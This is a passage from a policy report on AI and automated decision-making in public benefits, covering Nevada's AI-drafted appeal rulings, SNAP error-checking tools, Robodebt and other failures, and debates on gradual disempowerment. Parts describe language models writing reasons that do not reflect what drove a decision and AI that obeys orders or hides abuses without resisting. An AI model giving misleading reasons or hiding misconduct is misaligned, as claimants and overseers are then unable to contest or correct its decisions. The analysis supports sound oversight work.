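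Canadian courts can overturn unfair or unreasonable decisions under ordinary administrative law, but an objection to the use of software may fail if an official made the final decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected to the government's use of Chinook, a program that helps officers process applications. The Federal Court upheld the refusal and dismissed the objection because an officer, not the software, had made the decision.

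In October 2024, Australia replaced the tribunal that had heard the Robodebt cases. Like the old tribunal, the new Administrative Review Tribunal can set aside a benefits decision whether or not software made it. The main improvements concern what happens after someone wins. A panel can now decide cases that raise wider issues, and other tribunal members must take its guidance into account. A revived Administrative Review Council can also inquire into systemic problems. Both changes make it harder for a department to lose hundreds of similar cases without anyone noticing, although fixing the problem still depends on the department acting on the findings.

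From 10 December 2026, a 2024 privacy law will require organisations, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate and what personal information they use. Such a disclosure would have told Robodebt recipients that the department used software, but not how it had calculated their own debts.

Australia's existing transparency policy shows that disclosure rules have limited effect when nobody enforces them. Agencies had to publish statements about their use of AI by February 2025. Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* reports that six months after the deadline, researchers who looked at 224 agencies found easily identifiable statements for only 29, and 101 in total after a deeper search. A later report recommended putting the statements in one central location and asked the government to consider consequences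 for agencies that do not comply (Region, 2026).

### Do inventories come before remedies?

Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish visibility, which lets the state see what AI it runs, from contestability. They use the term "visibility-first governance" for a government that has put the first into effect while the second remains advisory, absent or a duty that no one outside can enforce. They found this pattern in North Carolina after interviewing nine members of the state's AI council and reading 49 documents from 19 states. The pattern is less clear across the countries described here:

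| Government | Public record of its systems | Protection specific to automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Inventories, ordered in 2020 | Notice, opt-out and appeal in 2024; notice and opt-out dropped in 2025 |
| North Carolina | Inventories and plans for public review, 2025 | Notice as an agency duty; challenge and correction only recommended |
| Australia | Transparency statements, 2025 | Disclosure in privacy policies, from December 2026 |
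| EU | First city registers, 2020 | A 1995 directive, then Article 22 from 2018 |
| Britain | Standard for the register, 2021 | Inherited from EU law, relaxed in 2026 |
| Canada | Published assessments from 2019, register from 2025 | Notice, explanation and recourse from 2019 |

The American and Australian governments started by disclosing their automated systems, while the EU gave people rights long before its cities published registers. This may be because a governor or president can order an inventory alone, but a right that people can enforce usually needs a legislature, and a complaints office needs staff. How long a rule lasts also depends on its form. The US requirement to notify people lasted about a year because another memo could remove it. Article 22 of the GDPR has lasted much longer, though Parliament could still weaken Britain's version.

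General appeal rights complicate the comparison. Someone refused public assistance in North Carolina can already request a county hearing and then a state hearing before going to court. These remedies predate every AI inventory and can overturn a decision regardless of how the agency made it. But the applicant has no enforceable right to know that AI was involved and have an AI-related error corrected.

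Gaikwad and colleagues also suggest that inventories and public plans may build trust before anyone can use them to correct a mistake, and that legislators may then think the problem is solved. They have not shown that this happens, but North Carolina's plan could provide a test. It recommends a public feedback system by December 2026 and disclosure of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027. If the office that receives the feedback can only collect opinions, or the disclosure does not tell claimants how to appeal, the state will have made its use of AI more visible without making its decisions easier to contest.

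## What changes when agencies use generative AI?

Most systems that claimants have challenged in court applied a formula or produced a score. Generative AI writes text, so agencies can use it for work that once required an official, such as summarizing a file, drafting a decision with its reasons, or answering a question. A claimant may get a well-written explanation where older software supplied a stock phrase, but that explanation can be wrong or unrelated to how the result was reached.

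### What the federal count leaves out

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI of all kinds for 2025, including 445 high-impact ones. The total was 69% higher than the 2,133 uses listed in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* implies that the total more than doubled, but its 2024 figure of 1,757 was apparently an early tally. Some of the increase came from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 because it began listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%.

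The inventory counts projects rather than decisions, so a system that screens a million benefit claims counts the same as one that identifies dolphins from photographs. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of projects with a reported status were in the pilot stage or earlier. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risks.

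The count excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. It also excludes the states, which run Medicaid, food stamps and unemployment insurance. It includes little detail about everyday chatbots because OMB lets agencies report off-the-shelf products in aggregate. By 2025, more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If an employee uses one to summarize a claimant's file, the inventory may show only that the agency has a chatbot.

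### Nevada's unemployment appeals

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In 2024 the state hired Google to automate much of the writing. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, Google's tool takes a transcript of the hearing and searches a database of state unemployment law and past appeals for relevant passages. It then drafts a ruling for the referee to check and sign.

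Officials have given conflicting accounts of the rollout of Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the employment department's chief information officer said the tool was already in use and four times faster, and the backlog was "pretty much caught up". But The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that in March 2026 the department was still preparing to launch the tool, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. The tool therefore probably did not clear the backlog. A later opinion column, *Wrong answers, faster*, says the tool has been rolled out and claimants cannot opt out.

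The contract requires the tool to produce rulings that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and did not gather information from all the documents. The department's director says both faults have been fixed. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts, and claimants would depend on referees to catch them. Wrongful refusals and wrongful payments also count equally against the target. It's hard to judge the 90% target without knowing how often referees err without the tool.

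The time saved may be smaller than the state first suggested. The tool takes about five minutes and the referee's review can add 10 to 30 more, while a simple ruling takes as little as 10 minutes without AI. The largest savings would come from long hearings with several witnesses, but those are probably also the cases where a draft is most likely to miss something.

Nevada's referees have an advantage over many human reviewers because they have heard the claimant speak. But writing a ruling is also a check, because a referee who has to explain why someone loses may discover that the evidence doesn't support that outcome. A referee can sign a finished draft without working through that explanation.

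### Why food-aid errors became expensive

The federal government has always paid the full cost of food stamps, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Under a 2025 law, states with payment error rates of 6% or higher will have to pay a share of benefits from October 2027. The share will be 5% if the error rate is below 8%, 10% if it is below 10%, and 15% if it is higher, with a temporary exemption for states with the very highest rates. The national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, according to USDA (2026), the department that runs the program.

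Officials calculate the error rate by adding up overpayments and underpayments to households in the program and dividing by total benefits. Wrongly rejecting an eligible applicant does not count as an error, as Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) point out in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*. A separate measure covers wrongful rejections, but it carries no comparable penalty.

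In an invented example, a state pays out $1 billion in benefits, $70 million of it in error. Because its error rate is 7%, it owes $50 million. It then demands extra documents from households whose cases look doubtful. These households had been receiving $100 million, including $20 million in overpayments, and all of them drop out. The state now has $50 million of errors in $900 million of benefits, so its error rate falls to 5.6% and it owes nothing. The households have lost $80 million that they were entitled to.

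*Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* (Rachidi, 2026) supports the rule, arguing that the debate has overlooked low-income households, the people most affected by improper payments. A family usually has to repay an overpayment even if it did nothing wrong, and state agencies were responsible for more than half of the money overpaid in 2023, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026). Catching a mistake before payment spares the family a debt. If wrongful refusals also cost states money, the rule would encourage states to catch mistakes early without encouraging them to refuse benefits.

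### AI that checks food-aid cases

States are now buying AI to lower their error rates. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines fixed rules with AI built on a Google platform, and looks for mistakes or inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a payment. In March 2026, David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months. In about 1,500 of its case reads, it found more than $150,000 in potential errors, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). That is about $100 a case, but *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case incorrectly.

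Nevada and West Virginia chose a product from SAS, the company that supplied Houston's teacher scores. It is a predictive risk score rather than generative AI, and it ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error and how much money is involved. Nevada says that it has not caused any wrongful refusals or delays. The three states have different amounts at stake:

| State | Error rate, 2025 | Likely cost to the state in 2028 | Reported results of the AI check |
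|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 9.89% | $300 million | More than $150,000 in potential errors |
| Nevada | 6.22% | $50 million | $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months |
| West Virginia | 6.69% | $30 million | None yet; fully operational by early 2027 |

Nevada spent about $1 million on its system and West Virginia nearly $900,000, so either purchase would pay for itself many times over if it brought the state below 6%. But the official error rate will be a poor test of whether the software works, because each state's rate comes from a small sample of cases. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that the typical margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so Nevada could fall below 6% by luck, or improve and still have to pay.

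Training data may also limit what a model can learn. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) notes that the public data on errors cover only households that were still eligible for some aid. Training on these records would give a model no examples of families the state had wrongly turned away.

Michigan emphasizes that caseworkers make every decision. It tells applicants that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Few people would gather from this that AI has read their file. A family might be refused because the tool wrongly flagged its income, a caseworker asked for another payslip, and the family missed the deadline. The refusal letter would probably give the missing payslip as the reason. That would be true, but the family would not learn that the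 tool's mistake had prompted the request.

Federal guidance partly addresses this problem by requiring states to get approval before they use machine learning to assess food-aid cases. Their request must explain how they will audit the tool's individual actions if someone appeals. In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan asked the state for records showing whether it had sought approval, and whether caseworkers can see the tool's reasoning or only its output (*Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, 2026).

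### Writing and repealing rules

Agencies also use generative AI to make policy. Several use chatbots to help write rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government*. DOGE built a tool to pick out federal regulations for repeal, and the Transportation Department has planned to draft new ones with Google's Gemini.

Using software to write a draft does not make it unlawful. New rules and repeals must usually still go through public comment, so people can catch errors in the draft. But a tool that searches for regulations no statute requires will also find useful ones, which might include a rule that benefit letters must show how the agency calculated someone's income.

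Generative AI could help people take part in rulemaking, but it could also make it easier for agencies to ignore them. Caputo suggests that agencies could use it to work through large numbers of comments, while courts, Congress and the public use it to find the assumptions buried in a long technical record. But an agency that used it to reduce 50,000 comments to ten themes could overlook the one from a home-care worker who had spotted a missing exception.

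Some uses apply policy without making a formal rule. FedScoop reports that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, uses AI to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programs. Deciding what counts as a conflict takes judgment, and officials may make that decision for thousands of grants through the instructions they give the software. No one has to publish those instructions for comment.

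### Answering the public

Nebraska's motor vehicle department tested a Tyler Technologies AI assistant that answers residents' questions. It produced more than 3,400 referrals to online services and helped cut calls by 20% in some areas, according to StateScoop's *After successful DMV pilot, Nebraska expands Tyler Technologies AI tools statewide* (2026). The state then expanded its use of the company's AI. The figures show that people used the assistant, but not whether its answers were right, since calls also fall when people believe a wrong answer.

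A wrong answer from an agency can cause someone to lose benefits. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked the government how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff gave him an outdated rule, he followed it, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that bad advice could not entitle him to money that the statute did not allow. The same rule would probably apply if a government chatbot misled someone about an income limit.

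Agencies can reduce the danger by putting an official between the software and the public. Government Executive (2026) describes a pilot tool that answers caseworkers' questions about food-aid policy in plain language and cites its sources. Caseworkers can check those sources before telling a client anything, and the tool does not decide who is eligible.

### When the stated reason is not the cause

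American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency stated at the time, and they rarely question officials about what they were thinking. This works only if the stated reason is usually the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had made it up after deciding to add the question.

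A language model can create the same mismatch without anyone intending to deceive. It produces text piece by piece, each piece based on the text before it, so if an official asks for a result followed by reasons, the model writes reasons that fit the result, regardless of what produced it. Asking for the reasons first may help, but the result could still depend on something the draft never mentions, such as a foreign name or the angry tone of a claimant's letter.

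An official who signs an AI-drafted decision may also have different reasons from the ones it states. A referee might agree with a draft because she found the employer's witness convincing, although the draft relies on a missed deadline. The claimant would then dispute the deadline on appeal and never address the witness's testimony. If the referee signed only because the draft looked sound, the letter presents reasoning that no person carried out.

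People also conceal or misunderstand their reasons, but software is easier to test. Suppose a tool drafts a decision denying a woman benefits because she didn't look for work. The agency can add proof of her job search to the file and run the tool again. If the new draft still denies her benefits, the stated reason did not decide the case. The agency can also change only her name to see whether that affects the result. Such tests would give claimants something close to the explanation that the EU's top court described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but only the agency or someone else with access to the tool can run them.

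### Same file, different answer

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same file can produce different drafts. Brookings notes that officials can trace an ordinary database query step by step, but an AI system's reasons for suggesting a refusal may be hard to reproduce. If someone appeals, the software may now recommend the opposite result, with reasons worded just as confidently.

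Suppose a tool recommends refusal in 30% of runs on a borderline file. If the agency runs it once, two people with identical facts can get different results, and neither file will show that the case was close. If the agency runs it five times, there is an 83% chance that the recommendations will differ (1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵), and a difference is a good reason to have an official decide from the original records. Strong models can be very consistent when the facts are clear, as GPT-5 was in all 200 runs of the car crash case, but real files with missing pages and contradictory statements are a harder test.

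An official could also keep running the tool until it produced the answer she wanted. The agency should therefore save every draft, not just the one it used.

### The fact that the summary left out

Officials relied on summaries long before AI. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed assistants to sift and analyze the evidence as long as the decision-maker considered it. An AI summary seems to fit that rule, provided the official can tell when to look beyond it.

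Readers can't tell from an AI-generated summary alone what it has left out. For example, a man's file says that he resigned, which would normally disqualify him from unemployment benefits. But a text message on page 60 shows that his employer had just cut his pay by half, which may count as good cause for leaving. If the summary omits that message, he could lose his case even though every sentence in the summary is accurate. Nevada found a version of this problem in testing, when its tool failed to draw on all the documents.

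Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk that a summary will omit the decisive fact. If an AI tool keeps 95% of the facts in each file but treats them all as equally important, its summaries will omit the decisive one in 5% of cases. An agency can reduce this risk by having the tool link each finding to a page and list the documents it did not use. It could also send the summary before the hearing to the claimant, who is most likely to notice if a piece of evidence, such as a text message, is missing.

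### Updates that change the result

A vendor can replace the model behind a tool without the agency changing any rule. SAS says in its announcement of Nevada's food-aid system that the model will keep learning from new data each month. A family whose circumstances have not changed could therefore get a low score in May and a high one in June. Caputo's change trigger would require notice of material updates like these, but only from federal agencies.

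With generative AI, an official can also change the results by editing the instructions. If a supervisor adds "treat unexplained bank deposits as income", the tool may apply that reading to every case the next morning. This is the kind of hidden rulemaking that Citron found in Colorado's code. Unlike code, though, the instructions are in plain English that ordinary people can read, so publishing them would let claimants see and dispute the policy. The agency would still need test cases like Citron's, because a model may not follow its instructions exactly.

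### Help for the claimant

Generative AI can also make decisions easier to contest. It could turn a page of legal citations into a short letter, or translate a letter for a family that reads only Vietnamese. It could help someone write an appeal, which matters because the majority in *Goldberg* thought most welfare recipients could not argue effectively on paper. Faster appeals would help too, since a correct ruling that comes months late may not prevent an eviction.

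Some early evidence comes from a related field. In *For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment*, Hsu (2026) reports that Rasa Legal, a nonprofit, is using AI to help people clear criminal records that keep them from getting jobs, at an unprecedented pace. Many people are eligible to clear their records but need help with the process, so low-cost help can make a large difference even if the law stays the same.

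However, better writing cannot supply missing facts. A chatbot could have made Florida's Medicaid letters plainer, but families still would not have learned from them what income the state had counted.

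## What do past failures predict about deeper delegation to AI?

Governments that hand more decisions to AI will make mistakes, as they did with simpler software. In five of the best-documented failures, people outside the agency had to force a correction:

| Case | From launch to halt | Who forced the correction | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | About 4 years (2015 to November 2019) | Two recipients who sued | Welfare law, which required actual fortnightly income |
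| MiDAS, Michigan | About 2 years (October 2013 to 2015) | Claimants' lawyers | Due process, and the rule that fraud requires intent |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | At least 4 years for the unlawful nationality records (2014 to May 2018); the repayment rule lasted until October 2019 | The highest administrative court, which reversed itself, and the data protection authority | A new reading of the benefits law, and data protection law |
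| TennCare, Tennessee | More than 5 years (March 2019 to the August 2024 ruling) | A class of enrollees | Medicaid law, due process and disability law |
| Medicaid letters, Florida | About 17 years (2009 to July 2026) | A class of families | Due process |

Much of the delay in fixing these systems came after the agencies knew about the problems. Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers reported the false debts. The trial court in Florida found that the state had known of concerns about its letters since at least 2018, a finding the families' lawyers quote in *Response Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (Grusin, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026). The Tennessee judge found that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before fixing errors that affected the whole system, Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court* reported. Florida rewrote its letters within six months once a court put it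 under pressure to act. AI that finds errors sooner would therefore shorten only part of the delay.

### What made correction possible

People first have to see that something has gone wrong, and someone who loses Medicaid may not realize that the loss was a mistake. When Florida ended coverage for Lily Mezquita's ten-year-old son, she went to a state office, where staff told her he was ineligible, and she accepted their answer. The department discovered that he had been eligible all along only after she appealed the loss of her own coverage and it looked at pay stubs it had previously ignored.

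Deeper delegation will probably make harm harder to see, because much of the new AI works before anyone makes a decision. If software chooses which families a caseworker calls about unclaimed benefits, a family it passes over gets no letter and has nothing to appeal. An agency could use the same software to tell every family which benefits they seem to qualify for, which would make missed benefits easier to notice.

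Lawyers also need a written rule to compare the result with. Robodebt broke a rule about fortnightly income in the same way every time. But a language model that decides whether someone had "good cause" for missing a deadline can be wrong without breaking any rule a lawyer could point to. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents could make legal rules much less stable by writing and reasoning at superhuman speed, although they might make the law more consistent. People could still check a decision if the agency published its standard and kept each version.

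Some judges or officials must be independent enough to rule against the agency. Automating an agency can leave the courts too far behind to do this, even though it does not make them less independent. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) warns that AI could let government act too quickly for judges to intervene in time. Ordinary software has already come close to this. Florida sent more than 182,000 people notices that they were no longer eligible in three months, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. The families sued in 2023, but the judge refused to order an immediate halt, so the terminations continued until January 2026.

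Lawyers and journalists need access to the system and to the people who run it. TDMR's *Judge Rules Thousands Illegally Booted off Tennessee Medicaid by Deloitte System* quotes the judge's statement that poor and disabled people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits they are owed. They did need lawyers, and the ruling came four years after the class action was filed in 2020. Lawyers can question officials under oath, but this helps only if the officials understand their own system. Florida's department did not know how its software grouped the names in its letters. Even fewer officials might be able to explain a complex AI model. But lawyers with access to the model could run it again on a changed file, which they can't do with a caseworker's memory.

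An agency needs a way to keep working when it switches the software off. Michigan could end its fully automatic fraud findings because employees could still review claims. Other agencies have less to fall back on. In April 2024, callers to Florida's benefits line asked for a live agent 1.38 million times and reached one 32% of the time. In Tennessee, the legal aid lawyer Gordon Bonnyman said in a story carried by ArcaMax, people who go to a county office for help do not sit down with "a real human being". Further automation would probably leave agencies with fewer trained staff.

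The court order required Florida to continue people's coverage until the state fixed its letters, which suggests a partial substitute for trained staff. A default that favours the claimant needs few employees and gives the agency a reason to fix the problem quickly. It works for people who already receive a benefit, but an agency whose software has failed cannot simply approve every new application.

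### Would governments still need their citizens?

These conditions help only if the government obeys its courts and cares what the public thinks. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments stay responsive partly because they need people's work and cooperation. Citizens pay taxes on their wages, and they staff the government's offices, police forces and armies. If AI did most of this work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to represent its citizens.

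This could happen without anyone planning it or the AI seeking power, if governments handed over one task after another because AI was cheaper or faster. Politicians might still make the decisions in name while relying on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and to write and interpret those laws. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued that liberal democracy arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

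The history of welfare gives this argument mixed support. Governments pay pensions and disability benefits to many people whose work they do not need, and *Goldberg* gave hearings to people with very little economic power, so votes, laws and moral beliefs must be part of why governments respond. But workers also support these programs because they may need them one day, and the five failures in the table mostly hurt people who could not put much pressure on the government.

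*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply, accepts that states could neglect citizens whose work has lost its value, but argues that power would pass to a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. In its view, they would keep control unless the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its users did not intend. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would see the danger coming and be few enough to agree on a response.

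A woman disputing a benefits decision loses influence whether a small group keeps control or no one does, but the two cases call for different remedies. Laws that restrain officials are still aimed at the right people in the first case, but have no one to restrain in the second.

The reply also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. The delays in Australia and Florida are a reason for caution, because the problems there continued after they were understood. Those failures affected a minority, though, and many more people would have a reason to act if most voters were losing influence. The reply adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish or incompetent. It also suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests, but such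 an AI would help a claimant only if the agency had to respond to it.

Others question particular steps in the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that taxes matter much and thinks ordinary people already have little influence. But he agrees that governments need people to do their work, and that this may not last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

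### Officials who refuse

A government that needs people to carry out its orders risks their refusal. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) recounts the sociologist Max Weber's view that the ideal civil servant would carry out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Obedient AI could meet that standard better than any person. But human officials are also moral agents, whom others can hold responsible for what they do.

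According to O'Keefe and colleagues, US officials sometimes resist orders because the law protects them if they refuse to break it, a later administration could prosecute them if they comply, and some orders offend their conscience. AI systems have none of these reasons to resist unless someone builds in a substitute. They would also keep government secrets by default, whereas human employees have exposed abuses such as the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. In a more recent example from Lawfare, a career official's disclosure about withheld military aid to Ukraine led to impeachment proceedings against President Trump.

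In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) describes the federal bureaucracy as very hard to govern because millions of employees make decisions that no president can supervise. AI could apply a president's preferences to all of those decisions, and Rozenshtein thinks today's technology is enough to do this.

AI could also remove the leniency that comes from limited staff. Legislators may set harsh penalties because they expect officials to ignore minor violations. Suppose the penalty for reporting income late is $1,000 and officials pursue one case in 20, so the average late reporter pays $50. If AI pursues every case, the average rises to $1,000 without any change in the law. Rozenshtein notes that courts might see this as an improvement because it would treat identical violations identically. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that perfect enforcement could end civil disobedience,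 which people have used to resist unjust laws.

Refusal by government staff has had mixed results in the benefits cases. Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data to get people the right result, and a fully automated agency would have had no one to do this. But Robodebt went ahead despite objections from government lawyers. The official who disclosed the Ukraine matter had more effect because the information reached Congress, which could act on it.

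Officials can also obstruct policies that voters chose. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) accepts that AI could help new leaders carry out their voters' wishes quickly. But it warns that an authoritarian leader could impose their own wishes just as quickly by changing the AI's rules, without replacing tens of thousands of people. In the United States, officials' power to resist such a leader is weakening even without AI. Caputo reports that the federal government has reclassified some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will.

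One proposed substitute is to build AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises this proposal, which comes from O'Keefe and others. The difficulty is deciding whose reading of the law the AI should follow. An AI that accepted the legal opinion defending Robodebt's income averaging would have raised the debts, while one that rejected it would have overruled the government's lawyers. A workable design might have the AI stop and refer the dispute to an independent body, such as a court.

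### Lessons from delegating to agencies

Legislatures have long delegated power to experts they cannot fully supervise. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks what people who want to use AI to govern AI can learn from administrative law. An agency knows more than the legislature that created it and may drift from its original purpose, and an AI system could present both problems.

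Caputo draws several lessons from how US law handles agencies:

- Delegation should have a limited purpose, as when Congress gives an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.
- People should keep the most important decisions, just as Congress must speak clearly before an agency can settle a major question.
- Overseers who cannot judge a technical decision can still require the real reasons for it and check that the decision-maker considered the evidence.
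- The public should take part, because affected people know things that experts do not.

For example, an AI company might let an AI propose the level of risk at which a new model needs extra testing, and have a person who is accountable for the decision accept or reject the proposal.

The paper is about governing AI, and Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, but its lessons also apply to government benefits. For example, limiting what an agency delegates fits Citron's advice to leave discretionary decisions to people. A requirement to give reasons is harder to apply to AI, because a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Caputo hopes that research into how models work will eventually reveal more about an AI's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Procedures also depend on honest officials, and a rule requiring reasons would not have stopped those who misled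 Australia's Cabinet about Robodebt.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

Systems that work well rarely lead to lawsuits or inquiries, so the five cases can't show how often automation fails. They may also make correction look faster than it is, because researchers know mainly about the failures that came to light. Suppose ten systems have serious faults. Agencies correct five of them after four years each, and the other five are still running, unnoticed, after ten years. The average correction time for the known cases is four years, but the average for all ten will be at least seven.

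Most of the five failures also involved simple software and bad human decisions. A modern language model could have pointed out the flaw in Robodebt's income averaging. Such a warning would prevent honest mistakes, but Australian officials had already received legal advice against averaging. Better AI is most likely to help an agency that wants to get its decisions right.

Human bureaucracies also do lasting harm, as the persistent differences between asylum judges' decisions show. Caputo (2025) notes that algorithms are often easier to correct than people once someone has identified the problem. Slow correction of software errors therefore counts against automation only if officials' errors would have ended sooner.

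Cheaper AI could also change who appeals and who audits. A hypothetical family with a 40% chance of recovering $1,000 would gain $400 on average from an appeal, before costs. The family gives up if help with the appeal costs $500, but appealing is worthwhile if AI lowers the cost to $50. Courts and auditors could also use AI, as Caputo hopes, to examine records that are now too long for them to read.

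O'Keefe and colleagues ask how to keep government from having much better AI than the people it makes decisions about. Even equal tools could cause trouble if they led more people to appeal. If the share of people who appeal rose from 2% to 10%, an agency that refuses 100,000 claims a year would face 10,000 appeals instead of 2,000. The agency might then automate the hearings, and claimants would lose the independent decision-maker who made appealing worthwhile.

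### Predictions that can be checked

If deeper delegation makes decisions harder to contest, the effect should appear in figures that agencies can collect. The appeal rate is the share of unfavourable decisions that people appeal, and the reversal rate is the share of those appeals they win. Neither is enough alone, as this invented agency shows:

| | Before AI | After AI, fewer errors | After AI, same errors |
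|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Reversals | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals left uncorrected | 800 | 540 | 940 |

In both of the last two columns, the appeal rate falls from 5% to 2% and the reversal rate from 40% to 30%. An agency could cite these falls as proof that its decisions have improved, but in one of the columns more people are left with a wrong decision. To tell which had happened, officials would have to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the original decisions. Even in the better case, the chance that a wrongly refused person gets the mistake corrected on appeal falls from 20% to 10%.

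Florida offers an early test. If the old letters discouraged appeals by hiding the state's figures, the share of families who appeal after losing Medicaid because of income should have risen since the state fixed the letters. Some of these families should find mistakes they couldn't see before, such as a child missing from the household count. Researchers would have to exclude appeals by people who lost coverage earlier and received a special notice under the court order.

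If AI checks lead food stamp caseworkers to demand unnecessary documents, states that use the checks should refuse more applications for missing paperwork than similar states that don't. More of the people they refuse should also reapply within a few months and qualify. If the checks mainly catch real mistakes, repayment demands should fall and refusals for missing paperwork should not rise.

If referees in Nevada's unemployment appeals are relying too much on AI drafts, a second official who decides the same cases without seeing the drafts should disagree with the referees more often in cases with long hearings than in cases with short ones. That gap should also be wider than it was before referees had the tool.

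Time to correction has two parts that should be measured separately. The first runs from launch until the agency has good evidence of a fault, and the second runs from then until it has corrected every affected case. Cheap AI audits should shorten the first. The experience of Australia and Florida suggests that they will shorten the second only where delay has consequences for the agency. The size of those consequences probably matters too, since Dutch penalty payments for late compensation decisions did not make the responsible office decide on time.

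If officials' refusal is an important check, agencies that replace staff with AI should have fewer internal objections and disclosures, while outside auditors find as many serious faults as before. If the auditors find fewer faults too, the drop in disclosures may only mean there was less to disclose.
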